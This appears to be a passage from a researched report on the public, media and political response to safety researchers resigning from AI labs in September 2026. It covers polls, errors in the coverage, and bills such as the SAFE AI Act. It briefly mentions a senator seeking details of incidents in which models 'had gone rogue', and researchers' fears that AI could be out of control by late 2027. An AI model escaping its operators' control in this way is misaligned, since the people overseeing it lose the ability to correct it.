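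YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The rise among liberals could have come at any time in those three years, so it is weak evidence of the effect of one week in September. But if the warning had frightened everyone who read it, worry should have risen among conservatives too. A later Economist/YouGov poll, from 18 to 21 September, shows a similar split. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious.

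In Britain, too, that week's warnings prompted YouGov to look at public opinion, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing concern.

Americans' policy preferences are more moderate than the extinction figures might suggest. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that they want to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to Benton's position than to a ban. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

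### Mistakes in the coverage

AFP quoted Coxon as saying "playing with our lives" in its headline and first sentence, but he had written "gambling with our lives", which the same report quotes correctly a few paragraphs later. The French verb *jouer* can mean either, so the French agency may have translated his words into French and then back into English. The difference matters a little because "playing" suggests that the companies do not take the danger seriously, whereas Coxon's complaint about Anthropic was that its staff understood the stakes and gambled anyway.

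The Straits Times (2026) ran the same report on 9 September with another error, dating Pachocki's blog post to 13 September, four days later. AFP had probably written "Sunday" and an editor had replaced it with the date of the wrong Sunday.

Newton called Sharma "a fellow safety researcher", which implies that Coxon was one too. Coxon worked on pretraining, as SiliconANGLE reported on the first day. A reader who thinks he worked on safety will assume that he had tested Anthropic's safeguards and found them inadequate. Newton also dated the resignation to Monday, as Nolan had. That Monday was Labor Day, so the working week started on Tuesday.

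Lichtenberg's Fortune article listed Benton among the Anthropic safety researchers who backed Coxon. Benton had called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", but he had left Anthropic about two weeks before the article and was speaking as a former employee. Within two days, one outlet had counted him as a current employee who agreed with Coxon and another had counted him as a new resignation. Fortune disclosed that its journalists had used generative AI for research on the article and that an editor had verified it.

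News coverage also exaggerated Chughtai's departure. *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job* (Charles, 2026) reported it on 16 September, but Chughtai had been a research engineer and had left in July. SmarterArticles later wrote that Coxon had resigned "days" before Hubinger's post, but the gap was less than an hour and a half.

The errors in dates and quotations were harmless, but most of the errors about people made the wave of resignations look larger, more recent or closer to the labs' safety work than it was.

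### The political response

Lichtenberg describes the political response as immediate and bipartisan. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had pushed in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell." In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models. These are the clearest examples of politicians responding to Coxon.

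Lichtenberg's Democratic-leaning example, Senator Bernie Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI development, is weaker because Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act before Coxon resigned. AFP mentioned the bill in its report the next morning. Coxon's post brought it more attention, including in Common Dreams's first-day coverage.

| Date | Reaction | What prompted it |
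|---|---|---|
| Early September | Sanders and Casar introduce their bill | Came before Coxon's post |
| By 10 September | Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell" | Coxon's warning |
| By 10 September | Two British politicians call for a treaty and a ban | Coxon's warning |
| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach |
| 14 September | President Trump dismisses "hoaxes" | Warnings about AI in general |
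| 16 September | Ursula von der Leyen invites the labs to talks | The companies' own efforts at pacing |

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He called OpenAI's handling of the breach "reckless" and asked for details of other incidents in which models had gone rogue. Coxon's post may have made that week a good time to announce an investigation, but OpenAI's conduct in July was enough to justify one.

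Trump's remark suggests that the warnings had become prominent enough for a president to answer. According to AFP's report, carried by RTL Today, he did not single out the people who had resigned. Two days later, European Commission President von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the largest labs to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She borrowed the industry's phrase from the July letter and the title of Amodei's essay. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said the same day that the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing.

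The resignations may have affected von der Leyen indirectly by prompting Amodei to publish sooner. He published four days after Coxon's post, but gave the speed of progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. The idea for the joint standards body predates the resignations. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Amodei publicly supported an organisation modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator, on 15 August, about a week before Engels became the first of the three to leave.

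The Center for AI Safety reported on 29 September that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI, and on 13 October that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House. Both steps came after the resignations, but neither has a known connection to them. Governments usually need more than three weeks to prepare such talks, so preparations for the dialogue with China probably began before Coxon posted.

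By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

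The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the departing researchers wanted, because it combines Benton's outside checks with a way to enforce the slower pace that he and Coxon hoped for. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress had passed it that day, they would not have begun until June 2028. That is about half a year after the date by which Coxon thought things could be out of control.
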